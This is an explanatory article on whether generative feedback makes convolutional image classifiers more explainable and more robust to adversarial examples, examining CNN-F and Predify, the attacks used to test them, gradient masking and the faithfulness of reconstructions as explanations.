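# Does generative feedback make a convolutional network more explainable and harder to fool?

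## Convolutional networks, generative feedback, and what counts as fooled or explained

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program that learns visual filters from labelled examples. In the ordinary design, activity runs one way, from the pixels through a series of layers to a score for each class. Generative feedback adds connections from higher layers back to lower ones, which engineers train to rebuild the lower layers' activity. The idea comes from neuroscience, and most of the founding work on convolutional versions dates from 2018 to 2024. The designers of these versions claimed that the rebuilt activity shows people how the network interprets an image, and that repeatedly using it to correct the network's activity makes the network harder to fool. How well either claim holds depends a good deal on the definitions of "shows" and "fool".

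### From pixels to class scores

The basic operation is the convolution, in which a kernel, a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. A layer has many kernels, each producing its own feature map, and the next layer convolves those maps in turn. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains how to calculate the size of a map. For example, a 3×3 kernel has only two possible positions along each side of a 4×4 grid, so it turns sixteen numbers into four. Moving the kernel by more than one cell at a time shrinks the map further, and so does pooling, which replaces each small patch with its average or maximum. Between layers, a function called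 ReLU sets negative values to zero. The last layers combine the remaining values into one score per class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

Most of these steps discard information. For example, applying a kernel with weights 1, 1 to a row of three pixels with values 3, 1, 2 gives 3+1 and 1+2, or 4, 3. The row 2, 2, 1 gives the same result, so the output alone doesn't reveal which row produced it. A layer with many kernels keeps more information, so early layers may lose little. Pooling and ReLU lose more, and by the end the 784 numbers in a 28×28 greyscale picture of a shoe have become ten class scores. This loss is appropriate for classification, since the label shouldn't depend on how the laces lie, and is a problem only when someone wants to recover the input from the output.

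### Running the other way

The usual tool for going back is the transposed convolution. It multiplies each element of a small grid by the whole kernel, writes the result into the corresponding place in a larger grid, and adds values where the patches overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this broadcasting and shows a 2×2 input and a 2×2 kernel giving a 3×3 output. Applied to the pair 4, 3 from the example above, with the same kernel 1, 1, the operation gives 4, 7, 3, which has the same length as the original input 3, 1, 2 but different values. Dumoulin and Visin state the general rule that a transposed convolution recovers the shape of the original input but not the input itself. They therefore advise against the older name "deconvolution", which suggests a true inverse.

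Feedback needs its own training to produce something like the right content as well as the right shape. In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) trained the forward weights of a small network with three convolutional layers to classify images, then trained separate feedback weights. The feedback from each layer doubled the height and width of the feature maps, then applied a transposed convolution with a 3×3 window to produce a guess, called the reconstruction, at the activity of the layer below (or at the image, for the lowest layer). The feedback training needed no labels and reduced the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the actual activity. The distance that remains is the reconstruction error.

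Generative feedback is trained to guess the pattern in the layer below with the smallest average squared error. When several lower-layer patterns produce the same higher-layer pattern, the best guess is their mean, weighted by how often each occurs in the training images. If the rows 3, 1, 2 and 2, 2, 1 were equally common, and no other row produced 4, 3, ideal feedback would return 2.5, 1.5, 1.5. It therefore fills in lost detail with what is typical. Alamia and colleagues also trained the same connections for classification rather than reconstruction. That feedback may improve accuracy, but it isn't trained to resemble the layer below, so it is not generative in the sense used here.

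Generative feedback is easy to confuse with backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, because both run from top to bottom. Even the arithmetic overlaps. Dumoulin and Visin write a convolution as multiplication by a matrix C; backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of C, and a transposed convolution with the same kernel does exactly that. What differs is the content of the signal and the time at which it runs. Backpropagation carries derivatives of a training loss, that is, how much the error would change if each activation changed. The training program uses them to adjust the weights, and once training ends an ordinary network classifies images without them. Generative feedback carries estimates of activity while the network is in use. The weights stay fixed and the activity changes. One iteration is a round of feedback followed by a renewed forward pass on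 the same image. (Some feedback networks, that of Alamia and colleagues among them, do compute a gradient at this stage. It is the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to a layer's activity; it alters no weights and needs no label.)

The scheme comes from predictive coding, a model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. As Jiang and Rao (2021) restate it in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, each level holds estimates r of the causes of its input I, and a weight matrix U turns them into a prediction f(Ur). Connections going down carry predictions, and connections going up carry the errors, I − f(Ur). The estimates change step by step to reduce the sum ‖I − f(Ur)‖²/σ² + ‖r − r_td‖²/σ_td², plus terms for prior assumptions, where r_td is the prediction of r from the level above and the two variances express how unreliable each signal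 is. Each level's estimates are therefore a compromise between the evidence from below and the expectation from above. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), Mumford had proposed most of this earlier, but without simulations. Rao and Ballard built a small network and showed that it could account for some puzzling recordings, in which certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. In the model, these cells signal prediction errors, which are smaller for a long line because it is easier to predict from its surroundings. The convolutional versions differ from the original mainly in keeping the ordinary forward pass, so that features travel up and not only errors. *Predify* (2021) describes a way to add reconstructing feedback to a trained network, and matches its feedback, memory and error-correction terms to the 1999 equations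 one by one.

### Fooling a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. The change is usually limited by epsilon (ε), the largest amount by which any pixel value may move. An ε of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which people barely notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have a large effect. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum over n inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The same ε can therefore change the sum more in a larger image, which has more inputs. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of 0.05, shifting each value by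 8/255 moves the sum by almost 5.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since about as many of its shifts run against the weights as with them. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier that had never seen altered images misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and versions trained on randomly noisy images did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. A network's resistance to noise is thus poor evidence of its resistance to attack, and many results in the literature on feedback show only resistance to noise. Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share under a stated attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights.

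Three attacks recur in this literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. The attacker uses backpropagation to find how the loss L changes with each pixel of the image x, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one the attacker projects the image back into the allowed range, which means trimming any pixel that has moved by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from many random points within that range and found that the runs ended at closely similar losses. They conjectured that no attack working from gradients alone would do much better.
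- SPSA, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, does without backpropagation. The attacker draws a random pattern of +1 and −1, one for each pixel value, adds a small multiple of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple from another copy, and runs the network on both. The difference between the two outputs gives a rough slope along that pattern. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimated gradient, and the attacker then steps and projects as in PGD. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this older optimisation method into an attack.

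Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from the worst examples an attack can find against its current weights. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss that the attacker maximises over the allowed changes to the input. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack. This result has mostly held up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured 47% when they attacked the same defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

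Many other defences did not hold up, usually because of gradient masking. Masking makes the attacker's gradients uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Uesato and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the loss under the worst possible change and the loss under the change that a particular attack finds. Published robust accuracy reflects only the second, so it can overstate robustness but not understate it. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scored 75% when they replicated its original evaluation, which used adversarial examples made for an undefended network. It scored 0% when they attacked the defended network itself. According to Athalye and colleagues, the warning signs of masking include one-step attacks beating iterative ones, attacks that ignore the gradient beating attacks that use it, and attacks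 sometimes failing even with no limit on the change. Repeated iterations are a known cause of masking, so there is reason to suspect it in feedback networks. The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

### Explaining a decision

The most common visual explanation of a convolutional network is a heatmap laid over the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) computes one from the last convolutional layer. It takes the gradient of one class's score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions to get a single weight for that map. It then computes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero. The remaining positive values mark the regions whose features raise the score. The method works on an existing network without retraining, but the heatmap is coarse. For the networks of the time it had 14×14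 cells, too few to show why the network labeled an animal a tiger cat specifically. A reconstruction can show details such as stripes and ears, which is much of its appeal as an explanation.

Detail makes a picture more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. ​Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.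 Users would soon learn when to trust the system, but none of the highlights would accurately explain how it reached its answer. Their advice on models with built-in explanations applies directly to feedback networks: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They do not require perfect faithfulness, and propose judging it by degree rather than as present or absent.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. Over 200 test images, the tighter maps were less faithful to what the network used. When the evaluation restored the regions each map ranked as most important first, the network's confidence recovered more slowly with Grad-CAM++ (an area under the curve of 0.774, against 0.888 for Grad-CAM), apparently because the network used the whole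 hand. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a faithful heatmap will look badly placed if the network relies on the object's surroundings.

Such tests have their own problems. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast scans in order of supposed importance and tracked a classifier's confidence, where a lower average means a more faithful map. When they blacked out the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead excluded the patches from the model's internal computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Their model was a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and it was not very accurate. Still, blacking out part of an image creates an input unlike anything in training, and that problem is not limited to transformers.

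### The two claims as arguments

The claim that generative feedback makes a network more explainable draws on the view that perceiving means testing hypotheses about the causes of sensory input, which Jiang and Rao trace to Gregory (1980). They illustrate it with an experiment in which each eye sees a different picture. People perceive one picture, then the other, switching every few seconds even though the pictures don't change, as if two hypotheses were competing.

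1. A higher layer's pattern of activity amounts to a hypothesis about the image.
2. The feedback connections receive that pattern and not the image, so everything in the reconstruction comes either from the pattern or from what the feedback weights learned in training.
3. The class scores come from the same pattern.
4. Therefore a person who looks at the reconstruction sees the hypothesis behind the answer.

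The last step is doubtful because a higher layer can hold much that the class scores ignore, such as the colour of a background, and feedback trained to rebuild everything will rebuild that too. Feedback can also add typical details. A reconstructed cat may have whiskers because the cats in the training images had them, even if the network detected none in this one.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues gave an influential version of the argument for robustness in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020). They introduced CNN-F, a network whose answer must agree with its own reconstruction, and expected it to turn altered images back into clean ones.

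1. An attacker's change is small in every pixel and resembles nothing in ordinary images.
2. Feedback trained on clean images produces activity of the kind that clean images cause.
3. So an altered image conflicts with its reconstruction, and the conflict consists largely of the attacker's change.
4. Moving the lower layer's activity towards the reconstruction and repeating the forward pass removes part of that change, and further iterations remove more.
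5. Therefore the network returns to the answer it would have given for the unaltered image.

The reconstruction comes from higher layers that the attack has already disturbed. If those layers still mostly reflect the true class, the feedback corrects the image in the right direction. If the attack has succeeded there, the feedback may rebuild a clean-looking example of the wrong class and pull the image towards the mistake. Explainability and robustness are therefore in some tension, because a reconstruction that follows the network's answer more closely can reveal that answer better but can do less to change it. A designer can make the reconstruction less dependent on the answer by also feeding it information from lower layers, though this makes it less clear what the picture explains. A white-box attacker who knows about the feedback can also search for changes that the feedback will faithfully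 rebuild.

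## CNN-F, a network whose answer must agree with its own reconstruction

Huang and colleagues built CNN-F (convolutional neural network with feedback) to put their argument about robustness into practice. CNN-F produces feedback by running its forward weights in reverse from the class scores, whereas the small network of Alamia and colleagues had separate feedback weights. This makes the reconstruction depend closely on the answer. A second channel of information, made of on/off switches, weakens this dependence, and much of what CNN-F can and can't do depends on that channel.

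### A generator with switches

The feedback takes the form of a deconvolutional generative model (DGM), which Tan Nguyen, one of the group, had proposed with others in 2018. A DGM describes how a picture could arise from a label. The model first draws a label y, with all classes equally likely, and the transposed weights of the last layer turn the label into a coarse feature map g. Each entry of the map has a latent variable z, which works as a switch. The switch is on with probability e^(bg)/(e^(bg) + 1), where b is a bias, so with b = 1 an entry of 2 stays on 88% of the time and an entry of 0 half the time. Entries whose switch is off become zero. A transposed convolution then spreads the remaining entries into the larger map below:

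g(ℓ − 1) = W(ℓ)ᵀ ∗ (z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer number, W(ℓ) contains that layer's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two maps entry by entry. The model repeats this step down to the pixels and treats a real image x as the generated image g(0) plus Gaussian noise.

A label specifies a sandal but not where its straps go, so the reconstruction also needs the switches, which supply that detail. In use, CNN-F copies the switches from the forward pass instead of drawing them at random. A switch is on where ReLU let a value through, or where pooling found the largest value in its patch. Fashion-MNIST is a standard set of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The first layer of the network for this set has 32 feature maps and thus more than 20,000 switches, for a picture of 784 pixels. A reconstruction can therefore resemble the input quite well even when the label at the top of the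 network is wrong.

A toy network with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose the image is (2, 1). Hidden unit A computes the first pixel minus the second, which is 1, and unit B computes the second minus the first, which is −1. ReLU passes A and blocks B. If the class score is three times A plus twice B, it is 3. When the network runs backwards from a label of 1, the label sends 3 to A and 2 to B. B's switch is off, so only A contributes to the generated image, which is 3 × (1, −1), or (3, −3). With both switches on, it would have been (1, −1). Multiplying (3, −3) by the original image pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 6 − 3 = 3, which equals the class score.

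Huang and colleagues prove that this holds for the full network. A class's score is proportional to the overlap g(0)·x between the input and the image generated for that class, plus a term η(y, z) that collects the biases. The generated image acts as a template, and the score measures how well the input matches it. With the switches held fixed, this template is also the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, up to a constant, so the first round of feedback in CNN-F is nearly the same computation as backpropagation. The template looks like a shoe because training penalises differences between the reconstruction and the input. Because both directions use the same weights, this training also changes the classifier, even when it runs without feedback.

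### What has to agree with what

CNN-F looks for three things that fit together: a label ŷ, a set of switches ẑ and a set of image features ĥ. The features are the pixels themselves or the output of some early layer k. Huang and colleagues call the three self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two:

- ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | ĥ, ẑ)
- ĥ = argmax over h of p(h | ŷ, ẑ)
- ẑ = argmax over z of p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

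The network should also keep ĥ close to h, the features of the actual input. Otherwise it could settle on features and a label that agree with each other but not with the input. A wrong label can still satisfy all three conditions if the features and switches are consistent with it. Huang and colleagues expected familiar, clean images to satisfy the conditions after a single forward pass, and only unfamiliar or altered ones to need feedback.

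Theorem 2.1 concerns the first of the three conditions. It states that p(y | h, z) in the DGM has the same parametric form as an ordinary convolutional network with two modified operations, AdaReLU and AdaPool. The proof relies on three constancy assumptions:

- The generated features g(k) have the same length (the root of the sum of their squares) for every label.
- All labels are equally likely beforehand.
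- The sum of e^η(y, z) over all possible switch settings is the same for every label.

The DGM treats the image x as g(0) plus Gaussian noise. If the features are pixels and the noise variance is 1, the log-probability of a label is −½‖x − g(0)‖² plus the log-probability of the switches, plus constants, which include the label's log-prior because the priors are equal. Expanding the square gives −½‖x‖² + g(0)·x − ½‖g(0)‖². The first term doesn't depend on the label, and by the first assumption neither does the last. By the third assumption, the switches contribute η(y, z) and another constant. The remaining terms, g(0)·x + η(y, z), equal the class score up to scale. Applying a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives p(y | x, z).

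Huang and colleagues approximated the first assumption by adding a normalisation step that divides each feature map by its length. The second holds for balanced datasets such as Fashion-MNIST. Nobody can check the third directly, because 20,000 switches have 2 to the power of 20,000 possible settings. The theorem justifies reading a forward pass as the label step of a Bayesian calculation. It doesn't guarantee that repeated passes converge, and it has no bearing on whether the result resists attack.

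### One iteration by hand

The modified operations use the feedback to select which forward values pass through. A unit's forward value is f, and the feedback value at the same place is g.

- AdaReLU returns ReLU(f) if g is zero or positive, and ReLU(−f) if g is negative.
- AdaPool returns the largest value in a patch if g is zero or positive, and the smallest if g is negative.

Take a unit with forward value −2 and feedback −1. The feedback is negative, so AdaReLU returns ReLU(2) = 2, where an ordinary ReLU would have returned 0. With forward value 3 and the same feedback it returns ReLU(−3) = 0, where an ordinary ReLU would have passed the 3. A patch with values −4, 1, 2 and −1 pools to 2 under positive feedback and to −4 under negative feedback. In effect a unit is active when forward and feedback values have the same sign. (The notation is loose here. In the proof an active unit keeps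 its forward value, −2 in the first case, whereas the definition turns it into 2. The printed condition for a switch to be on, that AdaReLU's output is at least 0, is always true, and the conference slides of Huang and colleagues correct it to "not equal to 0".)

The features change too, but by a small step. The online update rule is

h_new = h + s × (g(k) − h)

where s is the step size. A feature of 1.0 with a reconstruction of 0.6 and a step size of 0.1 moves to 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 1.0) = 0.96. (The first version of the paper had no such step, and the reconstruction simply replaced the features.) *Predify* also mixes a layer's earlier activity with what the feedback returns. The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, then runs as follows:

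1. Encode the image as features h, run the ordinary network on them, and store the class scores and the switches.
2. Run the feedback from the scores and switches down to layer k. Huang and colleagues use the raw scores of all classes rather than the single winning label, so that the network's uncertainty carries over.
3. Move the features towards the reconstruction.
4. Run the network forward again with AdaReLU and AdaPool, and store the new scores and switches.
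5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

CNN-F takes its answer from the scores of the last iteration or from the average over all iterations. In theory, fixing two of the three quantities and finding the best value for the third cannot lower their joint probability, so the procedure should reach a local maximum. In practice, CNN-F chooses the switches greedily, layer by layer, takes partial steps on the features and feeds back scores instead of labels, so this guarantee no longer holds. Huang and colleagues found that the output was stable after five iterations, and that it stabilized sooner for clean images than for adversarial ones.

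### What the training rewards

Huang and colleagues describe three losses, each computed at every iteration. A cross-entropy loss rewards the correct label. A reconstruction loss measures the squared distance between the features and their reconstruction. A conditional latent likelihood loss rewards switch settings that the DGM considers probable for the label. In the reported experiments, these losses had weights of 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively, because the weights made little difference to robustness. The tested networks were therefore never trained directly to make the switch settings probable for the label, so one part of the Bayesian model was not fitted.

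Adversarial training uses a different target. When the input is an adversarial example, the reconstruction has to match the features of the clean original. This trains the feedback directly to remove an attacker's changes, which the self-consistency argument doesn't require.

The plain network needs comparable training because an extra loss can improve a classifier even without feedback. For ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, Huang and colleagues write in the appendix that both networks trained for 30 epochs on cross-entropy and reconstruction loss. That would be a fair comparison, but it seems to conflict with their reply to a reviewer who had asked for this control. They replied that the generative losses act on feedback signals and so have no counterpart in a purely feedforward model. For adversarial training, the appendix lists the reconstruction terms and a small additional loss on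 clean images for CNN-F but not for the plain network. Those comparisons may therefore measure the effect of the extra losses as well as the feedback.

### Fashion-MNIST, without and with adversarial training

The first test used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained without adversarial examples. The table shows the version of CNN-F trained with five iterations. The attack is PGD with 40 steps through the whole unrolled network, and ε is relative to a pixel range of 0 to 1.

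| ε | Plain network | CNN-F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| 0.025 | 39.3% | 69.8% |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 57.7% |
| 0.075 | 0.3% | 44.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 33.8% |

CNN-F scores ten points lower than the plain network on clean images, but its gain under attack is far larger. PGD lowers its accuracy more than the one-step FGSM, which leaves it at 53.7% for ε = 0.1, so one common symptom of gradient masking is absent. But these figures come from attacking the whole network, feedback included, which Huang and colleagues found less effective than attacking only the first forward pass, as if there were no feedback. AdaReLU and AdaPool have no usable derivative where they switch, so an attack on the whole network has to substitute smooth approximations, and the gradient has to travel back through a network several times as deep as the original. Huang and colleagues based their main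 results on the stronger attack, and CNN-F still did considerably better than the plain network. More feedback iterations helped in both training and testing, especially at large ε.

Forty steps of PGD reduce a plain network's accuracy to zero if it has had no adversarial training, so an adversarially trained network is a more demanding comparison. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on a mix of clean and adversarial Fashion-MNIST images, with ε = 0.3, and report that CNN-F was more accurate than the plain network both on clean images and under attack. When both had trained on FGSM examples, CNN-F was also more accurate against PGD, which neither had trained on. This suggests that it had learned more than how to resist one particular attack.

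### CIFAR-10 and the end-to-end attacks

The colour photographs of CIFAR-10 are a harder test. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, on seven-step PGD examples and also tested with seven-step PGD. A "first pass" attack targets the ordinary network inside CNN-F and ignores the feedback, while an "end to end" attack goes through all iterations. For the plain network, the two are the same. The transfer attack uses adversarial examples made for the plain network. All figures are accuracies at ε = 8/255.

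| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average of iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD, end to end | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA, end to end | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Transfer | – | 66.2% | 67.1% |
| Lowest figure | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |

CNN-F leads by 6.6 points when comparing the lowest figure in each column, and it loses almost no clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 46%. CNN-F's gain is real for the attacks in the table, but it is less certain to hold against a better attack, mainly because of the SPSA figures.

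SPSA should be a much weaker attack than PGD because it only estimates the gradient that PGD computes exactly. On the plain network, accuracy is 66.6% under SPSA and 42.3% under PGD, a difference of 24 points. The difference is 20 points when the attacks target CNN-F's first pass, but only two when they target the network end to end, with accuracy at 51.5% under SPSA and 49.4% under PGD. End to end, PGD relies on smooth approximations and a long backward path, while SPSA needs only CNN-F's outputs. The most likely explanation is that the end-to-end gradients are so poor that PGD gains little from computing them instead of estimating them.

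Huang and colleagues also varied the depth at which the feedback stops, and at least one variant gives stronger evidence of gradient masking. With a shallower stopping point and averaged scores, the complete CNN-F kept 67.4% accuracy under end-to-end PGD but only 45.6% under PGD on the first pass alone, with the same attack budget. A competent end-to-end attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the feedback. Here it missed adversarial examples that the first-pass attack found, because the gradient through the feedback did not lead to them, which is how gradient masking is usually defined.

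Athalye and colleagues list SPSA beating PGD as a symptom of bad gradients, but SPSA never beats PGD outright in the variant that the main table reports. The headline 48.9% also doesn't depend on the bad gradients, because it comes from the first-pass attack, whose gradients are sound. The table therefore doesn't show that CNN-F's advantage is an illusion, though it does show that nobody had yet attacked the complete system with gradients that work. If good end-to-end gradients beat SPSA by the 20 points seen on the first pass, robust accuracy would drop to about 31%, well below the plain network's. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, but nothing in the table rules it out.

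The "lowest figure" row also favors CNN-F more than it appears to, because it gives the lowest average over the test set, whereas an attacker may choose the best attack for each image. PGD can attack CNN-F by two routes but the plain network by only one. If the two routes break different images, the share that survives both is smaller than either figure. CNN-F starts with 78.7% correct, and 48.9% and 49.4% survive the two attacks, so the share that survives both could be anywhere from about 20% to 48.9%. CNN-F's advantage of 6.6 points holds only if the same images tend to fall to both attacks.

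Huang and colleagues note that an attacker who can query the network but can't see inside it can only attack end to end, and they suggest choosing a model for its end-to-end accuracy when this is the threat. The CNN-F in the main table is worse than the plain network by that standard, with 51.5% accuracy against 66.6% under SPSA. A variant trained with more weight on clean images did better. With averaged scores, it kept 68.8% accuracy under both end-to-end SPSA and end-to-end PGD, so the attack with gradients (PGD) did no better than the one without (SPSA).

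It is also unclear how much the CIFAR-10 network restores its features. With a step size of 0.1, one iteration closes 10% of the distance between a feature and its reconstruction, and two close 19% if the reconstruction doesn't change. Huang and colleagues give the number of training iterations as two in one part of the appendix and one in another, evidently for the same runs. If testing used as few, at least four fifths of any disturbance in the features remained when the network gave its answer. Huang and colleagues report in their slides that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises over the iterations while clean accuracy falls, so iterating does have some effect. But with so few iterations, the gain must come largely from AdaReLU and AdaPool, or from what the shared weights learned in training, and only in small part from a cleaned-up input.

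### Restored images as explanations

The evidence that the feedback helps people understand the network consists of pictures. Huang and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice of image space through a Fashion-MNIST image and drew arrows showing which way feedback moved other points on the slice. Near the boundaries between classes, the arrows pointed across them towards the original image. A second set of pictures shows images of clothes corrupted by Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in dim light) or a dotted line across the picture, beside the versions that CNN-F restored.

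Huang and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps at successive iterations. On PGD examples that the network got wrong at the first iteration and right at the second, the early heatmap covered the whole object or the whole image, and the later one concentrated on particular features. They interpreted this as the network's attention moving to what matters. But the heatmaps also narrowed on clean images, so iterating may simply narrow them whether or not there is a mistake to correct.

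A viewer can't tell how much of a restored sandal came from the class scores and how much from the switches. If the switches supply most of the shape, the picture mainly shows what the early layers detected, which is useful but doesn't explain the label. In principle, the DGM allows a better explanation. A class's score is the overlap between the input and that class's generated image, plus the bias term, so one could generate the "sandal" and "boot" templates from the same switches and see exactly where they support different labels. This comparison would have some claim to faithfulness, which can be tested separately. The published restorations instead mix the templates of all classes, weighted by their scores.

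The pictures and the best robustness results also come from different networks. The Fashion-MNIST model with ordinary training reconstructs down to the pixels. The CIFAR-10 model stops at the output of an early block of layers, so it produces no image to look at. That stopping point was chosen for robustness, since moving it from the third block to the fifth raised accuracy under first-pass PGD from 46.0% to 48.9%.

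### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published four reviews alongside the paper by Huang and colleagues. Three reviewers praised the idea and recommended acceptance. The fourth also liked the idea but found the evaluation unconvincing. Several of the reviewers' objections concern the problems described above.

One reviewer complained that the experiments compared CNN-F only with a plain network, not with other networks designed for robustness. Huang and colleagues replied that adversarial training was the best-established method and that CNN-F improved on it. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether a simpler addition to adversarial training would have helped as much. Another reviewer asked whether the plain network also used the normalisation step, since otherwise that step alone might have explained the results, and Huang and colleagues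 replied that it did.

The fourth reviewer called the datasets toys and asked for results on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues answered that MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were standard in work on robustness and still unsolved, and they added the CIFAR-10 results to the final paper. They reported no attacks on ImageNet, but they trained CNN-F on it from scratch. It classified 56.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 58.9% for the plain network.

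Two reviewers objected to the loss of clean accuracy, and the fourth suspected that the robustness might come from worse classification, since many forms of regularisation trade accuracy for robustness. Huang and colleagues replied that CNN-F is more accurate on clean images in its early iterations, so a system could use few iterations for easy images and more for hard ones. But the system would first have to recognise which images had been attacked, a problem they left to future work. The CIFAR-10 results are a better answer to the objection, because clean accuracy hardly changes there.

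The fourth reviewer found the restored images "very difficult to interpret" and asked for a version of the experiment that could fail, but none followed. One simple test could measure, for every image in the test set, whether the restored features are closer than the corrupted ones to those of the clean original, and compare the result with that of an ordinary denoising network. The second reviewer suggested testing the network on a Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. A network that fills in what it expects might draw the missing edges.

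The sharpest dispute was over how well CNN-F predicts brain activity. In the first version, Huang and colleagues reported that it predicted recordings from two visual areas of monkeys, V4 and IT, better than a plain network did. According to the fourth reviewer, a figure in the team's reply showed the plain network ahead in V4, the opposite of the original result. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper for its novelty, but noted that the original evaluation appeared to have been flawed and required the team to correct it and revise their claims. The conference slides still present CNN-F as the better predictor in both areas.

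### After 2020

No one appears to have independently re-tested CNN-F. The fullest later account is the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, *Understanding and Improving Reliability of Inference Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, 2024). Its chapter on CNN-F has one table of attacks for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, as in the paper, and no figure or table on neural recordings. The next two chapters cover certified robustness, which involves proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the label, rather than testing whether known attacks fail. Such proofs avoid the problem with SPSA and PGD because they don't depend on how well anyone attacks.

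*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), co-written by CNN-F designers Huang and Anandkumar, also uses a generative model to clean up attacked images. Its generator is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise step by step, which cleans the image before a separate classifier sees it. Unlike CNN-F's generator, it doesn't share weights with the classifier or start from its scores, so the cleaned image can't explain the classifier's decision in the way that CNN-F's templates might. Attackers again have to compute gradients through a long chain of steps, which makes the gradients unstable and takes a lot of computation. Researchers later found ways around this and exposed weaknesses in these defences too.

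Results from a related design give some reason not to generalise from small greyscale images. *Feedback-Gated Rectified Linear Units* (2023) describes autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, in which feedback controls which values pass through ReLU, as in CNN-F. Feedback made these networks more resistant to noise on MNIST but much more sensitive to it on CIFAR-10. It could also slightly improve performance on CIFAR-10, but not when the networks used batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activity during training. One proposed explanation is that feedback to whole filters, rather than to individual positions in the feature map, is too crude. CNN-F's feedback acts on individual positions, so it may not have the same problem.

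## Predify, which adds reconstructing feedback to a trained network

In CNN-F, the same weights carry activity up and reconstructions down, so training the feedback also changes the classifier. Bhavin Choksi, Milad Mozafari and four others in Toulouse avoided this in *Predify*, presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They took networks already trained to classify photographs, kept the forward weights fixed, and trained new feedback connections to reconstruct the networks' activity. They also released a Python package of the same name that adds such feedback to other networks in a few lines of code. Before the first iteration, the enlarged network gives the same answers as the original, so any later difference must come from the iterations. The group could also work with ImageNet photographs, on which nobody had reported attacks against CNN-F.

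### Training the feedback alone

The group used two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They divided VGG16 into five consecutive blocks of layers and EfficientNetB0 into eight. They added a transposed convolution to each block that reconstructs the block's input from its output.

As in the small network of Alamia and colleagues, the feedback weights were trained without labels, by reducing the reconstruction error after a single forward pass on each clean image. This took seven or eight hours on a single graphics processor. Training used no noisy images and did not iterate the feedback, so if iterating the feedback cleans up noisy images, the network was not trained to do that.

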